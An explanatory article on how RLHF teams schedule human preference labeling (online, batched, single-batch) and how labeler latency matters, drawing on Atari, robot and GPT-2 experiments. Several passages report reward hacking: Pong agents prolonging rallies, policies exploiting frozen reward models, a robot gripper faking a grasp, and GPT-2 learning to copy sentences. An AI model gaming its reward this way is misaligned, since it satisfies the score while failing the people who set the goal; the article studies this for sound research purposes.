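# Online and batched collection of human preferences, and the wait for labelers

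## How a model is trained on human preferences, and where the human comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a goal that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries of the same article, even without a formula for a good summary. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to produce outputs that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers then applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

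People take longer to label data than computers take to train on it, so a team has to decide when to collect labels. Labelers can work while the model trains, in batches between training runs, or once before training begins. The choice affects how well their judgments fit the current model and how long the computers sit idle.

### The loop

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy: a rule that produces an output for each prompt. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, spell out the correspondence. The prompt plus the text so far is the situation the policy faces, the next token is its action, and a reward function scores the text. Training starts from a model that already writes fluently and goes through four steps:

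1. The policy writes two or more outputs to the same prompt.
2. A person reads them and picks the best. One such judgment is a comparison.
3. A separate network, the reward model, trains on the comparisons until its scores predict which output the labelers would choose.
4. The policy trains to raise its score from the reward model, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It pays a charge, the KL penalty, for drifting away from the starting model.

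One pass through these steps is a round. A team can stop after one round or go back to step 1 with the newly trained policy as the writer.

People take part only in step 2. Policy training needs a score for every output the policy produces, which is far more than anyone could pay people to read, so the reward model scores the rest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 2 million outputs in each of its main training runs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and at most 60,000 human labels for any one run.

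Labelers also do jobs outside the loop. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first had contractors write good answers by hand, then fine-tuned the model on those answers before it entered the loop (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At the end, teams also have people check that the new policy beats the old one. But the comparisons are what a team may have to pay for again in every round.

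Ziegler's team asked labelers to compare answers instead of scoring them, because early experiments found that people struggled to give consistent scores and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. The team showed four answers at a time, since a labeler has to read the prompt anyway and can then judge several answers after one reading. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed labelers two summaries at a time. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap too much to count as 36 independent judgments.

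### Fitting the reward model

Teams usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. Training then adjusts the network to assign high probability to the labelers' choices.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Here the gap between two scores gives the chance that a labeler prefers one output:

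$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to what the labeler did:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that a labeler will choose A about 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the labeler chooses B, the gap in the formula becomes $-1$, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to about 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is also larger in magnitude when the labeler chooses B, 0.73 instead of 0.27, so the comparisons that contradict the reward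 model change it most.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its result. Teams therefore choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic call the same network a preference model and equate a score difference of 1 with about 174 Elo points.

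With four options, the sigmoid becomes a softmax, and the probability of choosing an option is its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. Ziegler and colleagues print this loss without its minus sign, so anyone coding it from their formula has to add the sign.

### Training the policy under a KL penalty

PPO works in small steps. It draws a batch of outputs from the current policy, scores each one, makes the outputs that did better than expected more probable and the others less so, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Then it draws a new batch. The quantity it raises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

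$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from $\rho$. The logarithm is positive when the policy gives an output a higher probability than $\rho$ does. Its average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

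Take $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main policies, and two possible summaries of one post. Summary A scores 2.0, but the policy now writes it about 1.2 million times more readily than the starting model did, a log ratio of 14. Its penalized reward is $2.0 - 0.05 \times 14 = 1.3$. Summary B scores only 1.6, with a log ratio of 2, and ends up with $1.6 - 0.05 \times 2 = 1.5$. PPO will favor B. (The 14 is a realistic figure: it was the average drift of their larger policy.)

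Bai and colleagues set the price at 0.001. At that rate A keeps 1.986 and B keeps 1.598, so A wins easily, and they remark that so small a penalty may be unnecessary. The setting matters a great deal in principle. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that perfect training would reach:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The ideal result is the starting model with each output reweighted by its score. At $\beta = 0.05$, an advantage of 0.1 in score multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{2}$, about 7. At 0.001, the same advantage multiplies it by $e^{100}$, and the policy would write little except what the reward model scores highest. In some of Ziegler's runs, $\beta$ instead varied to keep the drift at a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful text.

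The penalty encourages variety, since a policy that collapses onto a few outputs is penalized heavily. In Ziegler's style tasks, where the labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Finally, it keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

### Why the reward model goes stale

In the first round, labelers compare only outputs from the starting model. Policy training then changes that model, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the small amount of feedback, because a neural network trained on few comparisons has to interpolate and extrapolate from them, and it gives wrong values to some inputs it never trained on.

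Suppose the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and labelers tend to prefer the longer ones because the short ones leave things out. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true in this range. PPO then trains the model to write 90-word summaries because they score even higher, although no labeler has judged a summary that long and readers may dislike them.

The errors also become more common, because PPO makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including those that score well by mistake. Past some point, the score keeps rising while human preference for the outputs falls. Stiennon and colleagues measured this over-optimization in their summarizers.

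Bai and colleagues add a reason why the reward model is least reliable on the best answers. The starting model seldom writes an excellent answer, so the reward model learns a lot from the first batch of comparisons about telling bad answers from mediocre ones, but little about telling good answers from very good ones. Two very good answers are also harder to tell apart. The trained policy mostly writes high-quality answers, for which the reward model has the least evidence.

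Most projects combine two remedies. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the labeled outputs but limits how much it can change. Projects also update the reward model with fresh labels on the new policy's outputs, which requires asking people again.

### Three schedules for collecting labels

In fully online collection, people provide labels while the policy trains, and the reward model is retrained within the same run. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy produced behavior, people compared clips of it, and the reward model was updated on their answers and used to compute new scores for the policy. Each label therefore applies to behavior from a recent version of the policy.

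In batched collection, a team labels a batch of outputs, trains the reward model, freezes it, trains the policy against it, and then labels a batch of the new policy's outputs. The team usually retrains the reward model on all the labels collected so far, because human data is too expensive to discard.

In single-batch offline collection, the team gathers all its labels on the starting model's outputs before policy training begins and never corrects the reward model afterward.

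Time runs from left to right below, and the lengths are only illustrative.

```
Fully online
  people label    ====================================
  reward model      =    =    =    =    =    =    =
  policy trains      =================================

Batched           |---- round 1 ----|---- round 2 ----| ...
  people label    =======           =======
  reward model           ==                ==
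  policy trains            =========         =========

Single-batch offline
  people label    =====================
  reward model                         ==
  policy trains                          =============
```

Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, so a reader can easily mistake a schedule for its opposite. Ziegler and colleagues use "offline" for a single batch. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, several of them the same people, wrote that they had moved entirely to the "offline setting", meaning a series of large batches with retraining in between. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did much the same thing and called it "iterated online RLHF". They warn that this usage is unconventional, because they train a new model in each iteration, whereas "online" usually implies that the same model keeps training.

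In reinforcement learning more broadly, "online" generally means that a policy learns from behavior it has just produced, and "offline" means that it learns from a fixed log of past behavior. PPO always trains on the policy's own fresh outputs, so all three schedules are online in this sense, even the one in which the labelers finished before training started.

| Who | Their wording | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
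| Christiano and colleagues | "offline reward predictor training" | single-batch offline |
| Ziegler and colleagues | "online" | fully online |
| Ziegler and colleagues | "offline" | single-batch offline |
| Ziegler and colleagues | "batched" | batched |
| Stiennon and colleagues | "offline", also "batch" | batched |
| Ouyang and colleagues | steps "iterated continuously" | batched |
| Bai and colleagues | "iterated online" | batched |
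| Bai and colleagues | "static" dataset | nearest to single-batch offline, though an early preference model had already filtered some of the outputs |
| Reinforcement learning in general | "online" | any of the three; the word describes the policy's data and leaves open when people label |

### Latency and throughput

A laundry collects shirts on Monday and returns them on Thursday. With more staff and machines, it can handle 500 shirts a week instead of 50, but a customer who hands in a shirt on Monday still gets it back on Thursday. The number of shirts per week is the laundry's throughput, and the wait from Monday to Thursday is its latency.

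Label throughput is the number of human labels returned per day. Labeler latency is the time between sending outputs to people and getting back checked, usable labels. Hiring more labelers raises throughput and, on a large batch, brings the last label back sooner. But it does not shorten the time needed to read the prompt and outputs and check the work for any single comparison.

Teams also trade throughput against label quality. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to get more comparisons labeled, although a majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers more often than a single labeler did.

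The schedules differ in how much latency hurts them. Under fully online collection, the policy keeps changing while labelers answer a question, so a slow answer applies to an outdated policy unless the team pauses training to wait. Ziegler and colleagues point out that batched collection allows much slower answers. It also leaves time to check the labels before training on them, but each round includes a wait for labelers. Single-batch collection has only one such wait, however long it lasts.

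## Games and simulated robots, 2017: labels gathered while the agent learns

When OpenAI's team began training GPT-2 on human preferences, it required fast labels even for experiments that collected every label before training and could have waited. Ziegler and colleagues explain in an appendix that they "initially believed online data collection would be crucial". That belief most likely came from two earlier studies on Atari games and simulated robots, since four of the eight GPT-2 authors had worked on at least one of them. In those studies, policies trained only on early labels did badly, and collecting labels during training added very little burden.

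### Labeling inside the training run

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. Every task had a known score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. Each agent started from random weights. From time to time while it trained, a contractor saw two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or answered "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

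The agent acted, people labeled its behavior, and the reward model trained, all in parallel. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that the growing number of older labels would not outweigh those about the policy's current play.

The researchers asked for most labels early. An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from the untrained policy. After $T$ timesteps of training, the label rate was roughly proportional to

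$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

The labeling rate falls to half its starting value at 5 million timesteps and to a tenth at 45 million. Over a run of 50 million timesteps, about half of the remaining 5,000 labels arrive in the first 10 million and fewer than a tenth in the last 10 million. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels came before training, and the rate then halved after 2 million timesteps. The team wanted a decent reward model from the start but also had to save some labels for situations the policy would reach only later.

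| Task | Human comparisons | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight robot tasks | 700 | from 30 minutes |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | up to 5 hours |
| Robot backflip | 900 | under an hour |
| Simulated cheetah running on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | about 1,300 | about an hour |

The last three behaviors had no built-in score, and the researchers labeled those clips themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

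Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. Christiano's team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day of computing on a rented machine and about $36 for labor at the US minimum wage. Contractors booked slots in a shared spreadsheet. Sometimes they worked faster than the system could supply clips, and their instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page.

To see how much human error mattered, the team also ran the tasks with synthetic labels, which a program produced instantly by choosing the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human labels were generally between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. They did better than synthetic labels on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most Atari games, human labels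 did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each human result came from a single run, so small differences are not reliable.

The team offers three possible reasons for the shortfall: contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven rates. Uneven work is a problem only in live labeling. If a contractor labels a lot in one hour and nothing in the next, the labels are concentrated on what the policy was doing in the first hour. The Hopper robot improved irregularly because one contractor departed from the usual schedule.

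### Asking every question at the start

Christiano's team then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one variant, called "no online queries", they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. They used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, and averaged five runs on each robot task and three on each game. An appendix lists 5,000 labels for "pretraining" on Atari, which probably refers to the same variant, but having 500 fewer labels seems unlikely to explain much of any difference in results.

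The team singled out this variant for its poor performance, which they attributed to distribution shift. A reward model trained only on early clips captures only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximizes that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so its clips provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. A reward model fitted to those clips may score a winning shot no higher than another safe return. If labels were gathered during training, contractors would soon see clips of very long rallies next to clips of points won, and could choose the clips with points won.

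Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call the failure reward hacking in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the same project. In reward hacking, the policy gets a high reward without doing what people wanted. The failure appeared when feedback stopped early in training. Christiano and colleagues concluded that, in general, "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided ..."

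The experiment does not fully support that rule. The team compared labels collected throughout the run with labels collected only at the start, mostly from a policy that could barely play. They did not test a few large batches, each taken from a better policy than the last. The experiment therefore shows that one early batch can fail badly, but not how often a team has to collect new ones.

### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

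Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the method to nine games, six of them from the 2017 set. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard because a player has to explore for a long time before earning points. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved it with comparisons. They also used a different family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which tests whether the 2017 findings depended on one algorithm.

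The full schedule had 6,800 labels: 500 before the main training, then 6,300 at a rate that fell according to the same formula as in 2017. Other schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels. Training ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each, and the reward model stayed fixed within each iteration.

Most runs used synthetic labels, which arrived after every iteration. Human labelers worked through new clips about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations. At that pace, a full run lasts about 250 hours, a little over ten days. The researchers counted 750 labels an hour, so the 6,800 labels took about nine hours of work spread over those ten days.

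Even this live labeling involved gaps of several hours, during which the policy took 1.2 million steps. Human labels still did about as well as synthetic ones in most games. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, which Ibarz's team attributed to the labelers' choices and mistakes, with error rates between 5% and 10%. The team did not set out to measure the effect of delay, but their results do not suggest that a six-hour gap did much harm.

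Their test of frozen reward models produced much stronger evidence for live feedback. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This reward model had a great advantage over the one in the 2017 experiment, because its labels covered skilled play as well as early attempts. Even so, the new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with live labels, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the policy found loopholes in the reward model, so the score from the reward model rose while the true game score collapsed.

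Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. With live labels, performance sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but labelers could mark the exploit as bad once the policy used it often. The researchers report no comparable collapse for frozen reward models in the other six games. They suggest the risk is greatest where a policy can exploit rewards that the model gives at slightly the wrong moment.

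New labels don't fix a reward model if the labelers reward the wrong behavior. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz's labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes earned more reward by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

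*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda with Leike as its first author, cites both studies for the claim that policies learn to exploit frozen reward models. It recommends collecting feedback during training so that people can correct the loopholes. Language models have since shown a similar pattern. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model's agreement with expert judgments fell during training and rose sharply after each update.

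### Evidence for batches

Contrary evidence predated all of these experiments. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a question-answering program at Facebook on a teacher's reactions to its answers. In most experiments the teacher was a simulator that asked questions about short stories or films, told the program whether its answers were right, and rewarded only half of the correct ones.

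The researchers varied how many answers the program gave before it learned from the feedback, and found that this number had little effect on performance. In the most extreme case, the program answered a whole dataset of questions, trained on the feedback until it stopped improving, and only then answered a new set. The table shows its accuracy on the story questions after each of six iterations.

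| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the answers that earned a reward | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Predict the teacher's reply | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Predict the teacher's reply, with balanced data | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Imitation improved steadily from batch to batch, but the performance of the method that predicted the teacher's replies rose and fell sharply. Once the program answered almost everything correctly, the next batch contained too few negative replies to learn from, and the program began predicting the same reply every time. Its bad answers then produced a more balanced batch, and it recovered. Balancing the kinds of reply in the training data removed the problem, as did having the program answer at random half the time.

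Li and colleagues preferred batches because learning live from many people would require keeping the copies of the model that talk to each person synchronized, whereas one fixed model can answer thousands of questions for people to judge later. They collected feedback on 10,000 answers in a single batch from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Accuracy rose from 33% for the starting model to as much as 44%. They did not test live learning with people, so their evidence that live and batched learning perform alike comes entirely from simulation.

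A team that had just worked on Atari games might understandably have discounted this result. Li's program learned directly from the teacher's verdicts, with no reward model to exploit. Its questions also came from a fixed set, whatever it answered, while a game player's moves affect what it sees next. Training a language model on human preferences falls between the two cases. The prompts stay the same as the policy changes, as in Li's experiments, but the policy trains against a reward model that can be wrong, as in the games.

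### From clips to paragraphs

Live labeling in the games took little of people's time because each judgment was small. Christiano's team found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips the time grew in proportion to length. The team used the shortest clips for which that proportion held. Contractors needed only a sentence or two describing each task and a short guide to good and bad play, and a few hours of one person's work covered a whole run. Delays were also inexpensive, since the rented machine cost about $700 a month, or roughly a dollar for each idle hour.

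A summary takes far longer to judge than a clip of an Atari game. Ziegler's labelers saw a post or article of up to 500 tokens and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each. Reading all of that, about 600 words, takes more than two minutes at 250 words a minute. The best answer is also less clear. The researchers themselves chose the same summary out of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. A researcher can check an Atari labeler against the game score, but summaries have no such score, so checking a labeler means collecting more human judgments, which takes time that live labeling does not allow.

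Fresh labels were also less necessary for text than for games. The game policies started from random weights, or from imitation of a few recorded games, and no penalty kept them near the behavior that people had judged. GPT-2 could write fluent sentences before people made any comparisons, and a KL penalty kept it close to that starting point. Ziegler's team still had people label while GPT-2 trained, at a rate that fell over time as in the game experiments.

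## GPT-2, 2019: live labeling and its problems

Freelancers at Scale AI, a company that sells human labeling, judged GPT-2's outputs while the model trained. Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version on four tasks. In the two style tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book with 24 more tokens, and labelers picked the happiest continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, GPT-2 summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers explained each task with written instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

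### The label schedule

The team fixed in advance how many labels it wanted at each point in training. Let $n$ be the number of outputs the policy has produced so far (episodes, in reinforcement learning), $N_0$ the number of labels collected before policy training starts, and $N$ the total for the run. Before episode $n$, the system should have

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

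labels. The curve rises steeply at first and is flat by the end, so the early part of training gets most of the labels, as in the game experiments.

The largest summarization runs used 60,000 labels. Suppose that 10,000 of them came before training, which is an assumed figure. The schedule then looks like this:

| Episodes so far | Labels due | Episodes until 1,000 more labels fall due |
|---|---|---|
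| 0 | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| 500,000 | 31,875 | about 27,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | about 41,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 | about 88,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | run ends |

If the labels are late, training pauses. With only 31,000 labels in hand at episode 500,000, the computers would wait for the other 875.

To make pauses rare, the system sends out another batch of questions whenever the total sent so far is below $l(n) + 1{,}000$. The aim is to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers at any time. At the start of the example run, one label is due for every 20 episodes, so 1,000 waiting questions cover about 20,000 episodes, or 1% of the run. The queue also makes labels slightly out of date.

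The reward model trains once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, it starts again from the original GPT-2 with a new random final layer and makes a single pass through all the labels collected so far. In the example, this happens about every 2,500 labels. The schedule spaces labels further apart as the run goes on, so the first reward model lasts for about 50,000 episodes and the last for nearly 450,000, more than a fifth of the run. Even this "fully online" system is therefore a series of 20 stretches, each with a frozen reward model, and people keep labeling throughout.

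The team also tried using one network for both the reward model and the policy, partly in the hope that this would keep the reward model too strong for the policy to exploit. This failed because there were at most 60,000 labels for 2 million episodes. The shared network could keep scoring well only by training on the same labels many times, which made it overfit them.

### Half an hour per label

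OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, gives about 30 minutes as the usual delay between generating a sample and receiving its label. Under the assumed schedule, a run does not pause at the start if it completes fewer than 20,000 episodes in that time.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an attempt to reproduce the project from OpenAI's released code, gives a rough idea of the real speed. It describes a summarization run that took almost four days. If that run covered the same 2 million episodes, it got through about 10,000 every half hour, and a 1,000-question queue would have been ample. OpenAI's runs used different hardware and possibly a larger model, so they may have been faster or slower.

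If labels took a day, the policy would train for another 500,000 episodes at the same speed, a quarter of the run, before they arrived. To avoid a pause, the system would need almost 22,000 questions in the queue from the start, and the last of those labels would apply to the policy as it was a quarter of a run earlier. This would be close to labeling in large batches. The alternative is to leave the machines idle, and the machine in the Hugging Face run rented for about $31 an hour, compared with roughly a dollar for the one in the Atari experiments.

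So live labeling needed Scale to be fast, and Scale changed its usual quality checks substantially to deliver both subjective judgments and quick answers.

### What the live labels bought

Live labeling did not improve results on the style tasks. The team trained one policy on 5,000 labels collected live and another, the offline policy, on 5,000 labels collected entirely on the starting model's outputs. Three labelers then compared the two policies' continuations of each of 1,024 passages, and the majority vote decided the winner. The offline policy won 50% of the time on happy text and 48% on vivid description.

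These tasks left little room for improvement. The offline policy already beat the starting model 88% and 86% of the time, and increasing the labels from 5,000 to 20,000 made almost no difference. Ziegler's team suggests that the style tasks need very little data, since earlier work had found that a language model can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of labeled examples.

Summarization went differently. The table gives the share of articles on which labelers preferred the policy trained live on 60,000 labels.

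| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Offline policy, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Live policy, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Live policy, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| First three sentences of the article | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written reference summary | 96% | 84% |

The live policy won by about the same margin on both datasets. In the introduction, however, Ziegler and colleagues give the TL;DR figure as 71% instead of 64%, without explaining the difference. The 64% figure is safer because it comes with the full set of comparisons and a description of how the team made them.

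Even that gap may be partly due to chance. With 1,024 articles, the choice of articles accounts for only about three points either way, but differences between training runs are a bigger worry. The policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 on TL;DR, 40% to 60%, and narrowly lost to the one with 15,000 on CNN/Daily Mail. More labels shouldn't make a summarizer worse, so these results suggest that chance variation in a single training run can move a comparison by ten points or more.

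The team raises the same doubt in a footnote about ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE was about 3 points higher with live collection on CNN/Daily Mail (28.7 against 25.6) and 0.1 higher on TL;DR. The team warns that runs vary considerably, that repeating them with people is expensive, and that the gap may be "largely noise". The human comparisons used the same policies, so this variation could affect them too.

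Live labels probably helped with summaries, since results on two datasets agree and distribution shift gives a good reason to expect a benefit. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In its post, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that offline collection "performed poorly" and that the summarization tasks needed live labels. But the offline policy was worse than the live one, not useless, since it won 35% of their comparisons.

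Outsiders could not easily check the results, because OpenAI released code only for offline collection and only for a smaller model. Using that code, Hugging Face matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. Its summarization training was brittle, and it did not reproduce the copying behavior that OpenAI had reported.

### Three complaints

Ziegler and colleagues call live collection necessary for the best summaries and then list its disadvantages, under the heading "Online data collection is hard".

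"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" lists software complexity as the first problem with live labeling. Labeling, reward model training and policy training ran as one distributed system, which took much longer to build than three separate programs would have. A bug in any part broke the whole run.

Live labeling also made debugging awkward, because the labels depend on the policy, which depends on the previous reward model. A researcher who suspects a fault in the reward model wants to train it alone on a fixed set of labels, change one thing and train it again. The team often switched to offline training to find and fix a fault, then switched back.

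Their other complaint is about label quality. Scale had to adapt its checks to run faster than they were designed to, and even then quality was hard to maintain over a long run. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after training had finished, sometimes well after. Scale also evaluated its labelers while they worked, so by the time it identified a bad one, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers.

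Removing those answers later does not undo their effect on the policy. The next reward model starts from scratch, so it could train on cleaned labels. But the policy has already trained against the faulty reward model, and the next questions for labelers come from that policy.

Scale's method of catching bad labelers was also poorly suited to live collection. A few trusted labelers first learned the task and answered many questions about the starting model's outputs. Questions on which several of them agreed became benchmarks. Scale then mixed these benchmarks into the ordinary work, estimated each freelancer's reliability from the answers, and dropped those who did badly.

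At the beginning of a run, freelancers could not tell the benchmarks from the real questions, because both came from the starting model. As the policy changed, its summaries looked different, which made the benchmarks recognizable. A careless worker could then, in principle, take care only on the questions that looked like tests. The benchmarks also stopped testing judgment on the kind of summary the policy now wrote. Scale could have made new benchmarks from the newer outputs, but trusted labelers would have needed time to label them, and the run was waiting for labels.

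In an earlier design, labelers gave each output a score from 1 to 10. Scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the new policy's outputs. Two good labelers could also use the scale quite differently, and if most scores were 7 or 8, a lazy labeler could pass the filter with a simple strategy.

### How far the labelers agreed

To measure quality, the team sent 5% of questions to five different labelers. These repeats count toward the totals, so 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 different questions. After the experiments, two researchers each answered 100 of the repeated questions for two of the tasks. The table gives the chance that two people chose the same one of four outputs.

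| Who is compared | Happy continuations | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. In the body, Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers agreed with labelers 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on TL;DR. The appendix gives those same figures for agreement between two labelers, so one of the two places must be wrong. It is most likely the body, since the appendix breaks the numbers down in full.

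Because of the mistake, a reader of the body alone would think that labelers matched the researchers' judgment more closely on summaries than on style. The appendix figures show that they matched it less closely on summaries, where agreement was only 13 points above chance. On summaries, labelers also agreed with one another more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which could happen if many of them used the same shortcut. The evidence is weak, because that gap is not much bigger than the margins of error and all 100 questions came from the starting model.

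### Copying

After training on 60,000 live labels, GPT-2 had learned the shortcut of copying whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with about 1% and 3% for human-written summaries.

The policy copied selectively. On news articles, its summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The starting model also skipped such openings, so the team could not attribute this to the reward model.

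Part of the explanation for the copying is harmless. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When they checked 30 of the trained model's summaries from each dataset, 26 were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 6 on each for the starting model. The starting model already copied occasionally, and because its copies were accurate, labelers chose them and training made copying more common.

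Labelers preferred copied text even to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point, so accuracy does not explain the preference. OpenAI attributes it to labelers wanting to finish quickly, since they could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The team says it failed to notice and penalize this because collecting labels live made quality control harder.

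This weakens the main result in favor of live collection. The labelers who compared the live and offline policies came from the same service and had the same instructions as those who trained the policies, an arrangement the team itself calls "perilous". If those labelers chose copies, a policy could win by copying more. The team found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, which fits the idea that it copied less, but left that policy out of its accuracy counts. ROUGE does not settle the matter either, because copying the first three sentences scored 31.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, higher than either policy.

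Live labels kept the reward model accurate about which of the policy's current outputs these labelers would choose, and the labelers often chose copied sentences. As with the Pong and Breakout labelers, fresh labels could not correct a difference between what the labelers rewarded and what the researchers wanted, and they may have led the policy to exploit that difference sooner.

### A sign error overnight

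One run went wrong in a way that had nothing to do with the labelers. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward during training for happy text. Normally a flipped reward produces gibberish, because the policy also earns a bonus for drifting away from natural language. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too, so the penalty still worked as intended. In effect the policy trained to maximize

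$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

which favors fluent text that the reward model scores as badly as possible. The instructions asked labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon wrote nothing else, whatever passage it started from. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

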